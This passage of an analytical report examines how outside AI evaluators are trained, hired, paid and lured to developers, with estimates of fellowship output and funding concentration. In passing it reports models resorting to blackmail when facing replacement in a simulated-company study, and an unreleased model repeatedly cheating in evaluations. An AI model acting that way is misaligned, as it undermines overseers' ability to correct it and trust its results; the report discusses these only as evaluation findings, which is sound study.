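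Evaluators think long exposure to models is valuable. In her MATS profile, Megan Kinniment of METR recommends reading transcripts and says she feels lucky to spend time building an understanding of the models. *Apollo Research (AI Safety Evals) is hiring across Evals, Governance and Ops* (Joping, 2025) promises recruits an intuition for models' behaviour that almost nobody else has. That post is a recruitment pitch, and neither METR nor Apollo seems to have tested the claim. Apollo could easily test it by asking new and experienced staff to write down, before each campaign, how often they expect the model to show each behaviour, then checking whether the experienced staff's predictions are more accurate.

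### Learning inside the developers

Some of METR's staff now learn part of the job on a developer's premises. A METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 with access to the company's internal systems, and METR has since made such visits a regular part of the work. Its August 2026 advertisement for a *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes stays of up to several weeks inside a developer, probably alongside one to four colleagues. Between visits, the recruit practises, develops methods, builds tools and helps METR hire more people, which is the closest METR comes to describing planned training.

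Evaluators gained much deeper access that autumn. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. In November, Apollo Research announced a four-month pilot at OpenAI with six evaluators, covering training, evaluations and internal use of models.

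These evaluators still work for outside organisations, but they could pick up a developer's habits of thought during months in its office. Sending them to several developers in turn would reduce this risk, because they could see where the companies do things differently.

Such placements probably help experienced evaluators more than beginners. The cyberforensics post requires someone who has investigated severe security incidents from start to finish, which Ana has not done. She might benefit later, when colleagues return and teach her what they learned, but confidentiality is likely to limit what they can share. The work may also do less for her CV than an ordinary research project. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need its approval to publish.

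### Work tests, contracts and public evaluations

METR selects candidates mainly through work tests, according to its *Member of Technical Staff, Research*. The full process can include a coding test, a take-home task, interviews and a trial of about two days in the office. METR pays candidates for the tests and the trial, subject to visa rules, which makes it easier for people with other jobs to take part. The trial is part of selection rather than an apprenticeship, since two days is long enough to see how someone works but too short to teach them much.

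Contract work can last longer than a two-day trial. In June 2026, METR reported that it had hired full-time some of its strongest infrastructure contractors, who build and maintain the systems that evaluations run on. Such contractors learn METR's software and see how evaluations fail in practice, while METR can judge them on months of work.

Relying on this route would be unwise, though. METR doesn't say how many contractors it hired permanently, how long they had worked for it or how many it didn't keep. It mentions only infrastructure contractors, so there is no sign that someone paid to write test tasks or take part in a human baseline could get a permanent job the same way. METR's *General Expression of Interest* (2026) lets contractors and people who aren't quite ready to change jobs register their interest, but METR says it is unsure how many contractors it will need.

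Apollo's selection process takes less of a candidate's time. It consists of a screening interview, a take-home test of about two and a half hours, three technical interviews and a final interview with Hobbhahn. The technical interviews resemble the job, and Apollo doesn't use general programming puzzles. It requires no formal background and welcomes self-taught candidates.

Public evaluations are a good way to prepare for this. Apollo advises candidates for the evaluations engineer post to run existing tests from Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations for Inspect, and compare models on the results. For other posts it suggests building an agent evaluation. Candidates who do this will soon run into problems that evaluators face, such as a scorer that marks correct answers wrong because of their format. If they also report or fix the fault, an employer can inspect their work.

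For the 2025 software post, Apollo accepted having written or maintained a popular open-source tool as one way to show the necessary skill, alongside five or more years of professional work. METR has published Hawk, its platform for running large numbers of evaluations in the cloud, so outsiders can practise on the software its staff use. At least one government unit also uses Hawk.

Volunteers get much less help than employees, however. A project's maintainers may review a volunteer's code, but they don't have to explain how to design a better test or suggest what to learn next. Neither METR nor Apollo says how many of its staff started by contributing to public evaluations, so the case for this route is based on what the two employers ask for rather than on how often it leads to a job.

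### Who METR and Apollo hire

METR's founder, Beth Barnes, learned part of the work at developers. According to METR's *Beth Barnes*, she worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting deep learning progress and then, at OpenAI, evaluated code-writing models before their release. MATS's *Marius Hobbhahn* mentions the Apollo co-founder's doctorate in Bayesian machine learning and his forecasting work at the research institute Epoch. His career suggests that someone can learn to lead an evaluation organisation without having worked at a frontier developer.

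Several of METR's technical staff came from ordinary software companies. Thomas Broadley spent four and a half years as a web developer at Faire, an online wholesale marketplace. Paarth Shah worked at startups, including seven years at percipient.ai, and Mischa Spiegelmock co-founded two software companies. Kathy Garcia, who has since left METR, built software for biotechnology laboratories at Benchling for six years. Kinniment came from research instead. Her METR biography lists a master's degree from Oxford, a background in physics, and work at two research organisations concerned with long-term risks.

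None of these five biographies mentions a job at a frontier developer. They are too few to represent the whole staff, and four of the five describe people who build or maintain software, a skill they could bring from almost any technology company. Apollo's team page lists names and job titles but no earlier employers, so it doesn't show whether Apollo's technical staff have similar backgrounds.

METR's recent hiring also favours people with established skills. Its June 2026 report mentions excellent researchers from top doctoral programmes. In *Member of Technical Staff*, from the same year, METR was looking mainly for people to run evaluations and put more weight on software engineering than on research science. METR therefore only has to teach recruits how to apply their programming and research skills to evaluating models, which takes much less time than teaching the skills themselves.

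Both organisations are small. METR had about 20 people in late 2024 (METR, *Technical Recruiter*) and about 30 by mid-2025 (METR, *Senior Software Engineer*). The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, still called it a 30-person organisation in April 2026. In November, METR listed 25 technical staff. If all six people with access to Anthropic are among them, nearly a quarter of its technical staff work on one company.

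Apollo has grown faster. In January 2026, Apollo's *Team* listed 21 staff, 12 of them technical. By July, Apollo listed 36, including 27 technical staff. All 12 technical staff from January were still there, so the other 15 had joined within about six months.

That leaves few experienced people to teach the newcomers. If all 15 had arrived together and each had needed one day a week from an experienced colleague, each of the 12 would have spent a quarter of a five-day week teaching. In practice, the recruits arrived at different times and some presumably needed less help. Apollo Research was also still building its hiring and onboarding team in spring 2026, so technical staff probably did much of the work of settling in new colleagues.

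Apollo named 11 people on its evaluation team in November 2025 but only eight in its 2026 advertisement, so its growth doesn't mean that it has twice as many evaluators. Four people had dropped off the list and one had joined. The four were still at Apollo in July and may have moved to the separate team of software engineers that the advertisement mentions. Some of the 15 recruits may work on Apollo's monitoring and product team.

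### Pay and the shortage of staff

A Business Insider article from summer 2026 reported that METR couldn't find enough people even though it advertised salaries of up to $503,000. The Chinese financial site 金融界 repeats the article's figures in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) and says METR has 35 people. Barnes said METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money, but couldn't find the staff. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* also reports that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers.

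The $503,000 figure is the top of a pay range, so most recruits probably earn less. The table compares METR's pay with pay at Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute.

| Employer and post | Date of advertisement | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| METR, research scientist | 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 |
| METR, evaluation execution | 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 |
| METR, cyberforensics | August 2026 | $402,048–$578,583 |
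| Apollo Research, evaluations engineer | November 2025 | £100,000–£200,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute, misuse red team | 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 |

The 2024 figures come from METR's own hiring site. By Apollo's conversion, £200,000 is about $270,000, so the best-paid evaluations engineer at Apollo would earn less than the lowest salary METR offers for similar work. Part of the gap reflects the difference in pay between London and the San Francisco Bay Area. Apollo also offers its staff shares, which METR can't do because it is a non-profit.

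High pay can attract people who already have the right skills, but many of them work for AI developers, safety institutes or other testers. When METR hires an evaluator from one of these employers, the total number of evaluators stays the same. It rises only when METR hires someone from outside the field, such as a web developer, and teaches her the work.

METR's shortage also results partly from its standards. Barnes means that METR can't find enough people it wants to hire, and her remarks don't show how many applicants it turns away or how close they come to meeting its standards. Some of them might become good evaluators after six months of close supervision, but that would take up experienced staff's time, as it would at the UK institute. Irwin (2026) warns in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that training people may also take longer than many expect.

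METR pays for courses, conferences, AI safety education and management coaching, and one of its advertisements for a senior engineer lists mentoring among the duties. Apollo gives each employee $1,000 a year for professional development. That money could pay for a course on statistics or security, but a newcomer who needs help interpreting a strange transcript still depends on an experienced colleague having time to help.

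## How many outside evaluators the programmes produce

METR says it can't find enough staff, yet the training programmes reject most applicants. The number of outside evaluators the programmes produce each year helps show whether they are large enough. None seems to publish that number, but enough is known about their size for a rough estimate.

### Places and applicants

| Programme | Period | People | Applications | Length |
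|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 6.0 | Sep–Oct 2025 | 27 | – | 5 weeks |
| ARENA 7.0 | Jan–Feb 2026 | 29 | about 370 | 5 weeks |
| ARENA 8.0 | May–Jun 2026 | 26 | 571 | 5 weeks |
| MATS | Jun–Aug 2026 | about 120 | 2,203 | 12 weeks |
| LASR Labs | Jul–Oct 2026 | 14–18 (estimate) | – | 13 weeks |
| Valencia diploma | Feb–May 2026 | 40 | more than 600 | 150 scheduled hours |
| GovAI fellowships | all of 2025 | 74 | 18,000 | 3 months |

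The LASR estimate is 27 to 36 participants across its current and previous cohorts, assuming that each of the nine supervisors named for the two cohorts led one team of three or four.

GovAI reports 74 full-time fellows for 2025 in its director's introduction but 81 "Seasonal Fellows" in its chapter on training, and does not explain the difference. It expects to take around 100 in 2026.

The rows add up to about 330 people, but that total means little because the rows count different things. ARENA's figures are for people who finished, while those for MATS and Valencia are for places. GovAI's row covers a whole year, but the MATS row covers one cohort, and MATS has moved to three fellowships a year.

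Most of these people also aren't training to be evaluators. GovAI's fellows mainly study governance, and ARENA spends one week on evaluations. MATS has seven tracks, including theory, biosecurity and founding new organisations. Its *Autumn 2026* page describes one stream on stockpiling protective equipment against engineered pathogens and another on the mathematics of neural networks. Other streams are much closer to evaluation, such as one on scheming and one that builds benchmarks for defensive cybersecurity.

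The same person can also appear in several rows. ARENA says some of its alumni go on to MATS, LASR or another fellowship, Pivotal. Someone like Ana would be counted twice in the total.

### A low and a high estimate

A better method is to start with the number of graduates and narrow it down:

outside evaluators a year = graduates × share who go into evaluation × share who work outside developers − people counted twice

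The table covers the first two steps. The shares are assumptions, and so are some of the numbers of graduates.

| Programme | Graduates a year (low / high) | Share into evaluation, assumed (low / high) | Evaluators (low / high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 82 / 82 | 5% / 20% | 4 / 16 |
| MATS | 200 / 360 | 10% / 30% | 20 / 108 |
| LASR Labs | 27 / 36 | 10% / 30% | 3 / 11 |
| Valencia diploma | 30 / 40 | 20% / 50% | 6 / 20 |
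| GovAI | 74 / 81 | 1% / 5% | 1 / 4 |
| Total | 413 / 599 | | 34 / 159 |

For MATS, the low case assumes two cohorts of 100, the size co-executive director Ryan Kidd gave when raising money for 2026, and the high case assumes three cohorts of 120. For LASR, both cases assume two cohorts a year. The low figure for Valencia allows for up to ten dropouts.

The 30% estimate for MATS is close to the share of its summer streams that one analysis classed as dangerous capability evaluations, 11 of 34. The estimate is based on the assumption that about as many fellows stay in evaluation as trained in it. Some will have left the field altogether, since MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. ARENA's shares are lower because many of its graduates go on to more training, and those who become evaluators after a fellowship should be counted under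 that fellowship.

We then exclude evaluators who work for developers. If we assume that 60% work elsewhere in the low case and 90% in the high case, about 20 and 143 evaluators remain.

The last step is to remove people counted twice. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay found that 139 of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Subtracting 21.5% from the total would remove slightly too many people, because someone who did two fellowships should still count once. Of the 139, 80 had done another fellowship beforehand and 72 had done one afterwards, so 13 had done both. The 647 people had therefore filled at least 647 + 80 + 72 = 799 places, of which at least 152, or 19%, were repeats.

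The low case uses 19%. The high case uses 5%, because many of the repeats involved programmes outside the table, such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp. The real overlap could be higher than Clay found, because he relied on what people posted on LinkedIn and thinks they are less likely to list less competitive programmes.

- Low case: 34 × 0.60 × 0.81 ≈ 17 outside evaluators a year
- High case: 159 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 136 outside evaluators a year

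The high estimate is eight times the low one, mostly because of MATS, which supplies more than half of the evaluators in both. If another 10% of its graduates went into evaluation, the low estimate would rise by about 10 evaluators and the high one by about 31. MATS could narrow the range a great deal by publishing how many of its graduates evaluate models and who employs them.

Hiring figures suggest that 136 is too high. The UK AI Security Institute gained roughly 34 technical staff a year between 2024 and 2026. Apollo Research added 15 in the first half of 2026, and METR seems to have grown little. Even if Apollo kept up that pace for a full year, the three would gain only about 64 technical staff. Some of those would not be evaluators, and others would come from developers or ordinary software companies. Replacing people who leave would add to the number hired, as would hiring by universities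 and smaller testers, but a few dozen a year still seems more likely.

This estimate does not measure the programmes' counterfactual effect, because some graduates would have become evaluators anyway. It also leaves out people who learned entirely on the job, such as METR's former web developers.

### Demand from companies and the law

So far, the placements that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 involve six evaluators from METR and six from Apollo. If six developers each hosted six evaluators all year, they would need 36 people, about twice what the programmes produce annually in the low case. Most of the 36 would need experience, so a new graduate could at best replace someone who had gone to work inside a developer.

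The number of evaluators needed for Illinois's yearly audits, which start in 2028, will depend on how many companies the law covers and what the auditors have to check. The figures here are all assumptions:

- Small audits: 8 developers × 4 evaluators × 3 months = 96 months of work, or 8 people working full time
- Large audits: 8 developers × 10 evaluators × 6 months = 480 months of work, or 40 people working full time

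The smaller figure might be enough if auditors mainly check whether a company followed its own safety procedures, a job that also suits lawyers and accountants. Running new tests on every major model would require a number closer to the larger figure. Some evaluators already working inside developers might also do the audits, in which case the two demands would partly overlap.

MATS's next cohort is probably the last whose fellows can complete an extension before the audit requirement begins, and MATS closed applications for it on 6 September 2026. The cohort starts on 19 January 2027 and lasts 12 weeks, so fellows who then do the shortest extension, six months, will finish around the end of October. The summer 2027 cohort would finish the same extension in about March 2028.

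California's register of AI auditors doesn't by itself oblige developers to hire an auditor. It could make evaluators easier to count, but only if it separates people who test frontier models from those who, for example, check recruitment software for bias.

These promises and laws have not yet produced many openings for beginners at either the UK institute or METR.

### Too few trained people or too few junior posts

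Beth Barnes attributes METR's shortage to a lack of suitable people rather than a lack of money. MATS also calls reducing the risks from AI a "talent-constrained" problem, though as a training programme it has an interest in that explanation. If they are right, larger programmes would help.

But other evidence suggests that there are too few posts for the people who want them, or too few experienced staff to supervise new hires. In a series of interviews about hiring in AI safety, one organisation reported 670 applications for one job on special projects. Another hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready for the next stage. Yet organisations left posts unfilled for months, and some preferred a vacancy to the risk of hiring the wrong person. One applicant went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team.

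Those interviews covered AI safety in general rather than evaluation in particular. Of the 25 people interviewed, 18 were experienced professionals trying to enter the field, and most had come forward after reading an earlier article on the same problem, so they were probably more frustrated than the average applicant. Many of the jobs they wanted were in operations, policy or communications, where it may be easier to find capable people than in technical testing.

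A large number of applications also doesn't show that many applicants could do the job. Some hiring teams complained about AI-written CVs, and one found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. If only 1% of the 670 applicants were suitable, the organisation would have had about seven to choose from, which is plenty for one post but not a large pool of wasted talent.

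Repeat fellowships are also hard to interpret. Of Clay's 647 alumni, 11.1% did another fellowship after their first. The rate was 20.2% among alumni of ERA, another of the nine, and 6.9% among MATS alumni. Some people may have done a second fellowship because they couldn't find a job, while others may have needed six months of training instead of three to change careers. The lower rate at MATS could mean that its alumni find work more easily or that it takes people who are further along.

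The shortage of supervisors mainly affects employers. In summer 2022, MATS had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to its *Summer 2022* page. Four years later, it planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, so the average fell from more than four fellows per mentor to 1.2. A senior researcher can more easily spare an hour a week for a fellow than a day a week for a new employee.

METR, Apollo and the UK institute had roughly 150 technical staff between them in the second half of 2026. If one in four took on one newcomer a year, the three could absorb about 38, about as many as the few dozen evaluators the programmes probably produce. The one-in-four share is an assumption, and sending experienced staff to work inside developers would reduce it.

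Testers also need people to run recruitment and manage projects. GovAI describes the demand for such staff in AI governance as urgent. For summer 2026, it planned a fellowship track for people experienced in areas such as operations, programme management and communications. If a tester has too few of these people, its evaluators have to do the work themselves, which leaves them less time to teach.

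Both explanations are probably right, since there are too few experienced evaluators and more beginners than employers can supervise. Doubling the number of fellows would therefore do little good unless employers also created more junior posts. Testers could help show which problem is worse by publishing how many finalists they have for each post and why they reject them.

### Dependence on Coefficient Giving

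All five programmes have received money from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, so the programmes depend heavily on one couple's fortune.

Kidd describes MATS as "well-funded" by Coefficient Giving. After a grant in July 2024, ARENA received £817,200 in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025). LASR's fellowship received £230,010, according to Open Philanthropy's *LASR Labs Fellowship Program*. Coefficient Giving also paid for the Valencia scholarships.

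GovAI has a wider range of funders. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant of $2,995,207 to GovAI in February 2025, about a quarter of the $11.9 million that GovAI spent that year, though the grant may have been meant to cover more than one year. GovAI also received money from Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and individual donors.

The table shows the five largest funders of AI safety by expected giving in 2026, from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

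| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money may appear twice when one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure includes only grants it has made public. Longview's 2026 figure assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. With the bulletin's six smaller funders included, Coefficient Giving's share falls from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to a little over half in 2026.

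*Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) argues that funding concentration depends on how much grantees rely on a funder as well as on how many funders there are. It also claims that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. That was roughly true in 2025, when Longview was the clear exception. In 2026, Coefficient Giving is expected to give only about three times as much as Longview and four times as much as the OpenAI Foundation.

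A lack of money alone is unlikely to be keeping the programmes small. Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800, so another 100 would cost about $4.1 million, or 0.4% of what Coefficient Giving expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. The programmes' size depends more on whether Coefficient Giving's staff think additional places are worthwhile. If they decided the field had enough junior researchers, all five programmes could shrink at about the same time.

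Larger programmes might find another funder, but this would be harder for new ones and for individuals. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to both, is closing. EA Funds is launching a Transformative AI Fund for early-stage projects, with about $1 million to start. The organisation is betting that a lot of new money will soon arrive and that there are too few organisations to use it. This fits the view that the field lacks jobs more than trainees.

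The OpenAI Foundation, a possible alternative to Coefficient Giving, owns a large stake in OpenAI. A programme that relied on it would depend less on one couple and more on the fortunes of a company its graduates might have to test.

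## How many graduates go to work for AI developers

The estimate of 17 to 136 outside evaluators a year assumes that 60–90% of newly trained evaluators work outside AI developers. No programme seems to publish this share, and the available figures cover everyone who trained in AI safety, not just evaluators.

### What 647 LinkedIn profiles can show

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses the widest dataset, the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni and current participants of nine fellowships. Christopher Clay, who collected the profiles, found that about 80% worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. When a reader asked how many worked for frontier developers, he put the figure at 4.5%, or around 30 people.

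The total share at developers is higher than 4.5%, because Clay left out anyone explicitly on a developer's safety team. The 4.5% is closer to the share who went to developers for work other than safety, such as making models more capable.

Clay gives no total, but his figures set limits on it. About 518 of the 647 people worked in AI safety. If more than half of them were at non-profits, at most 258 were anywhere else, including governments, universities and ordinary companies. Even if all 258 were on developers' safety teams, adding the other 30 people at developers would make 288, or about 45%. The true share at developers is therefore between 4.5% and 45%, and probably well below 45%, since some fellows go into government and academia. The assumption that 60–90% of evaluators work outside developers fits within these limits, but they are too wide to give it much support.

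The sorting was also rough, because Clay used AI tools to extract the data and decided by eye who worked in AI safety, without a formal definition. Job titles are a poor guide because Anthropic and OpenAI call many of their researchers "member of technet staff", whether or not they work on safety. If a second reader moved ten people out of the safety category, the 4.5% would rise to about 6%.

Clay also could find only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and someone who left the field may not have done so. An official who tests models for weapons risks might not list her job there at all. Current participants raise the 80% figure, since a person in the middle of an AI safety fellowship presumably counts as working in AI safety.

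About a third of the profiles came from GovAI, Talos, Tarbell and IAPS, which train people mainly for policy or journalism. Developers probably hire fewer graduates of these programs than engineers from MATS, so the share who work at developers may be higher among technical fellows. Clay will share the data with researchers on request. Sorting it by developer and job type would answer the question much better than any figure now available.

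### What MATS and LASR Labs report

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. One person, or 1.4%, was working on AI capabilities, which means making models better at tasks rather than safer.

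MATS first reported 7%. It lowered the figure after finding that two people hadn't completed the programme in the period covered and that two others had replied too late to be in the main data. Including those two late replies would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS considers that misleading because it would count late replies only from people working on capabilities.

None of these percentages shows how many alumni worked for developers. MATS confirmed to a reader that people on developers' safety teams had generally chosen "alignment/control". One respondent, for example, was about to join an Anthropic team that builds deliberately flawed models for research. The reasons given included influencing safety policy at Anthropic and elsewhere, gaining experience at a leading developer, and saving money.

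The survey is now mostly of historical interest. When MATS ran it, the UK institute had only about 30 researchers, and many of today's jobs at testers and developers didn't exist. More than half of the alumni didn't reply, and those who had gone into capabilities work may have been reluctant to tell an AI safety programme about it.

The unofficial set of analyses includes a table based on MATS's 2025 survey, but it is less useful than it first appears. Its "frontier lab" column ranges from 50% to 100% by cohort, with an average of 81% (86 of 106 people) when weighted by number of respondents. If this were a share of employment, the great majority of these alumni would be working for developers.

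The count of 86 out of 106 respondents in the "frontier lab" column is very hard to believe. The "AI safety org" column has 101, so at least 81 people (86 + 101 − 106) must be in both. That overlap could occur if the table includes Anthropic and OpenAI among AI safety organisations. But 31 of the 33 respondents from the eighth cohort are in the "frontier lab" column, and that cohort seems to have taken place in summer 2025. MATS sent out the survey between July and September, so almost all of them would have had to get a job at a developer during the fellowship or within weeks of finishing it.

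The column definitions are blank. The column may contain a coding error, or it may record something looser, such as having worked with a developer's staff. Neither the 81% nor the figure for any single cohort is reliable evidence of where alumni work.

LASR Labs reports that 90% of alumni of its previous cohorts have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The employers it names include UK AISI, Apollo Research, the EU AI Act office and OpenAI's dangerous capabilities evaluations team. LASR doesn't say how many alumni went to each.

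### Anthropic's own fellowship

Developers also run their own fellowships. Anthropic started its programme as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. The programme now lasts four months, and more than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025. Fellows choose from projects that Anthropic's researchers pitch and shape the work with a mentor.

Some of these projects are evaluations. In one, fellows placed 16 frontier models in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to blackmail or other harmful behaviour when they faced replacement or a conflict over their goals. A fellow who worked on this project would have learned much the same skills as someone new to propensity evaluation at Apollo.

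Anthropic says on its page for autumn 2026 applicants that more than 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time on AI safety at the company. The page doesn't support the rate of over 40% that people sometimes quote. In a separate advertisement, Anthropic says that 25–50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer. If both figures cover the same cohorts, at least 70% of those offered a job accepted (35 ÷ 50).

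The 200 include fellows who hadn't finished. If 150 had finished, Anthropic hired more than 50 people through this route in under two years. The independent programmes probably produce outside evaluators at a similar rate, a few dozen a year, though many of Anthropic's recruits will work on other kinds of safety research.

Anthropic asks for applicants who would be interested in a full-time role, so many of them may have wanted to work there from the start. The hiring rate therefore doesn't show that the fellowship turned people towards the company. Still, a fellowship run by a developer differs from ARENA or LASR, because fellows spend four months working on the company's research priorities and a job there is one of the most likely outcomes.

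### Moves between testers and developers

Graduates' first jobs are only part of the answer, because people change employers. The UK institute has hired several leaders from developers, and Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, after three years there, to found METR. She told TIME (*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) that she wanted a neutral organisation to develop evaluations. She had also been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she could argue for safety more effectively from outside. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR also employs former staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

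Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni moved from outside evaluators to OpenAI. They were lead authors on an influential 2025 paper about monitoring models' written reasoning, which listed Korbak under the UK AI Security Institute and Balesni under Apollo Research. By summer 2026 both were safety researchers at OpenAI, where Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face.

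These names show that people move in both directions, but not how often. The rates matter a great deal. Suppose 100 evaluators start at outside testers. Each year 10% of those still outside move to a developer, and 5% of those at developers move back. After one year ten of them are at developers, and after five years 37 are. In the long run,

share at developers = rate of leaving ÷ (rate of leaving + rate of returning),

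which here is 10 ÷ 15, or two-thirds. If 20% returned each year instead of 5%, the figure would be 28 people after five years and a third in the long run. All these rates are invented, but they show why it isn't enough to point out that some people come back.

Surveys of recent graduates can understate how many eventually work for AI developers. Nearly a third of the respondents in MATS's 2025 table came from the eighth cohort and had barely started their careers. If more graduates move to developers than move back, the share working for developers will keep growing for years after such a survey.

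### Pay

Developers have an advantage even in trainee pay. Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The table compares this with pay mentioned in earlier sections, with pounds converted at Apollo's rate of about $1.35.

| Position | Weekly pay before tax |
|---|---|
| MATS fellow, winter 2027 | about $1,480 |
| LASR Labs participant, January 2027 | about $1,560 |
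| UK AI Security Institute, lowest research salary in 2026 | about $1,690 |
| Anthropic fellow | $3,850 |
| METR, lowest salary for running evaluations in 2026 | $5,500 |

An Anthropic fellow therefore earns more than twice as much per week as the institute's most junior researcher. This comparison somewhat overstates Anthropic's advantage, because the institute also pays a generous pension and Anthropic's stipend stops after four months. But a newcomer with offers from all of these programmes would still have a strong financial reason to choose Anthropic's.

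Experienced staff may find it easier to stay outside frontier developers. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI labs, and its advertised pay makes that plausible. The gap in total pay comes from shares, which a non-profit can't offer. If a developer matched a METR salary of $400,000 and added shares worth $1.2 million over four years, and the company's value then doubled, the shares would be worth $2.4 million, more than four years of salary. Someone who expects such growth would give up a lot of money by staying at METR, and even more by staying at the UK institute, where pay is lower.

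### The dispute over these moves

Some critics object that training programmes spend charitable money preparing staff for the companies that create the risks. One reader of Clay's analysis said the biggest question it left open was how many fellows work at frontier developers and how many now work on capabilities. The evidence so far suggests that few fellows go directly into capabilities work. Clay's 4.5% includes everyone at developers outside the safety teams, and MATS found only a handful of such people in 2024.

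The disagreement is harder to settle for safety staff. A former Anthropic fellow developed a way to block whole classes of "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards, after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic says this method was a key part of its protections for more dangerous models. People who expect Anthropic to release such models anyway will see this as a clear benefit, while those who think it would otherwise have had to wait may conclude that she helped it release a dangerous model sooner. Alumni surveys can't resolve this, because the two sides disagree about what the company would have done without her.

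Another objection is that testers who hope to work for a developer, or have friends there, will go easy on it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, says that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would generally have to step aside.

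Gyges also traces financial links. The main funders of Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. METR has largely stopped taking money from Coefficient Giving, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always meant for METR but admits there is no proof.

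These ties may give METR's staff reasons to be lenient, but they don't show that the staff have been lenient. METR revealed the scale of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident and found that an unreleased OpenAI model had repeatedly cheated in evaluations, as Business Standard reports. These findings were awkward for OpenAI, which is some evidence against the strongest version of the criticism. They can't show whether METR's staff would be equally tough on Anthropic, where Gyges thinks the ties are closest, or what a more distant tester would have added.

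The hope of a job can also make a tester stricter or more lenient. Finding a serious flaw is a good way to impress a developer that wants to hire people with that skill. Leniency is more tempting when the evidence is ambiguous. Ana, for example, couldn't easily hide the deleted log from her colleagues at Apollo. But if she were talking to the developer about a job, she could stop after one follow-up experiment and accept the harmless explanation.

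Such an effect would be very hard to detect from published reports. Suppose testers who later join a developer report a serious problem in 40% of their evaluations of its models, compared with 50% for other testers. A researcher would need about 380 reports from each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. At Apollo's pace in late 2025, about 25 campaigns a year, producing that many reports would take about 30 years, even if half were by future employees of the developer. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that testers don't soften their findings.

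It may be quicker to study evaluators' judgements directly. A tester could give the same ambiguous transcripts to several evaluators, some of whom plan to apply for jobs at developers, and vary the developer named on each copy. The tester could then check whether the would-be applicants were more lenient when they thought their preferred employer had made the model.

Defenders of these moves argue that developers need good safety staff and that former testers can improve outside scrutiny. Korbak's time at OpenAI supports this, since it gave METR's investigators a contact who had worked for a government tester and was likely to know what they needed. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi quotes a commentator who considers Korbak, Balesni and their colleague Jasmine Wang central to METR's investigation and to industry-wide efforts to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring.

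OpenAI fired all three in autumn 2026. Korbak says he was told it was because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

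The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Either way, the case weakens the argument that former testers working at a developer can protect outside scrutiny. They can help only while the developer trusts them, and colleagues who saw the three leave may be more careful about what they tell METR. In their letter to OpenAI's safety committee, the researchers said they feared this had already happened.

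The harm to outside testing also depends on who leaves. When a fellow joins Anthropic straight after MATS, outside testers lose one junior evaluator, but they already have more beginners than they can supervise. Someone who leaves Apollo after three years could have taught several of those beginners. Moves by experienced staff are therefore probably more harmful than the first jobs recorded in the programmes' surveys.

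### Rules on conflicts of interest and job moves

The testers' published rules deal mainly with money. METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies, or donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses the companies' models extensively for free. Gyges objects that this access is worth millions of dollars. METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments of companies. Its public summary of the policy doesn't mention staff looking for jobs at those companies.

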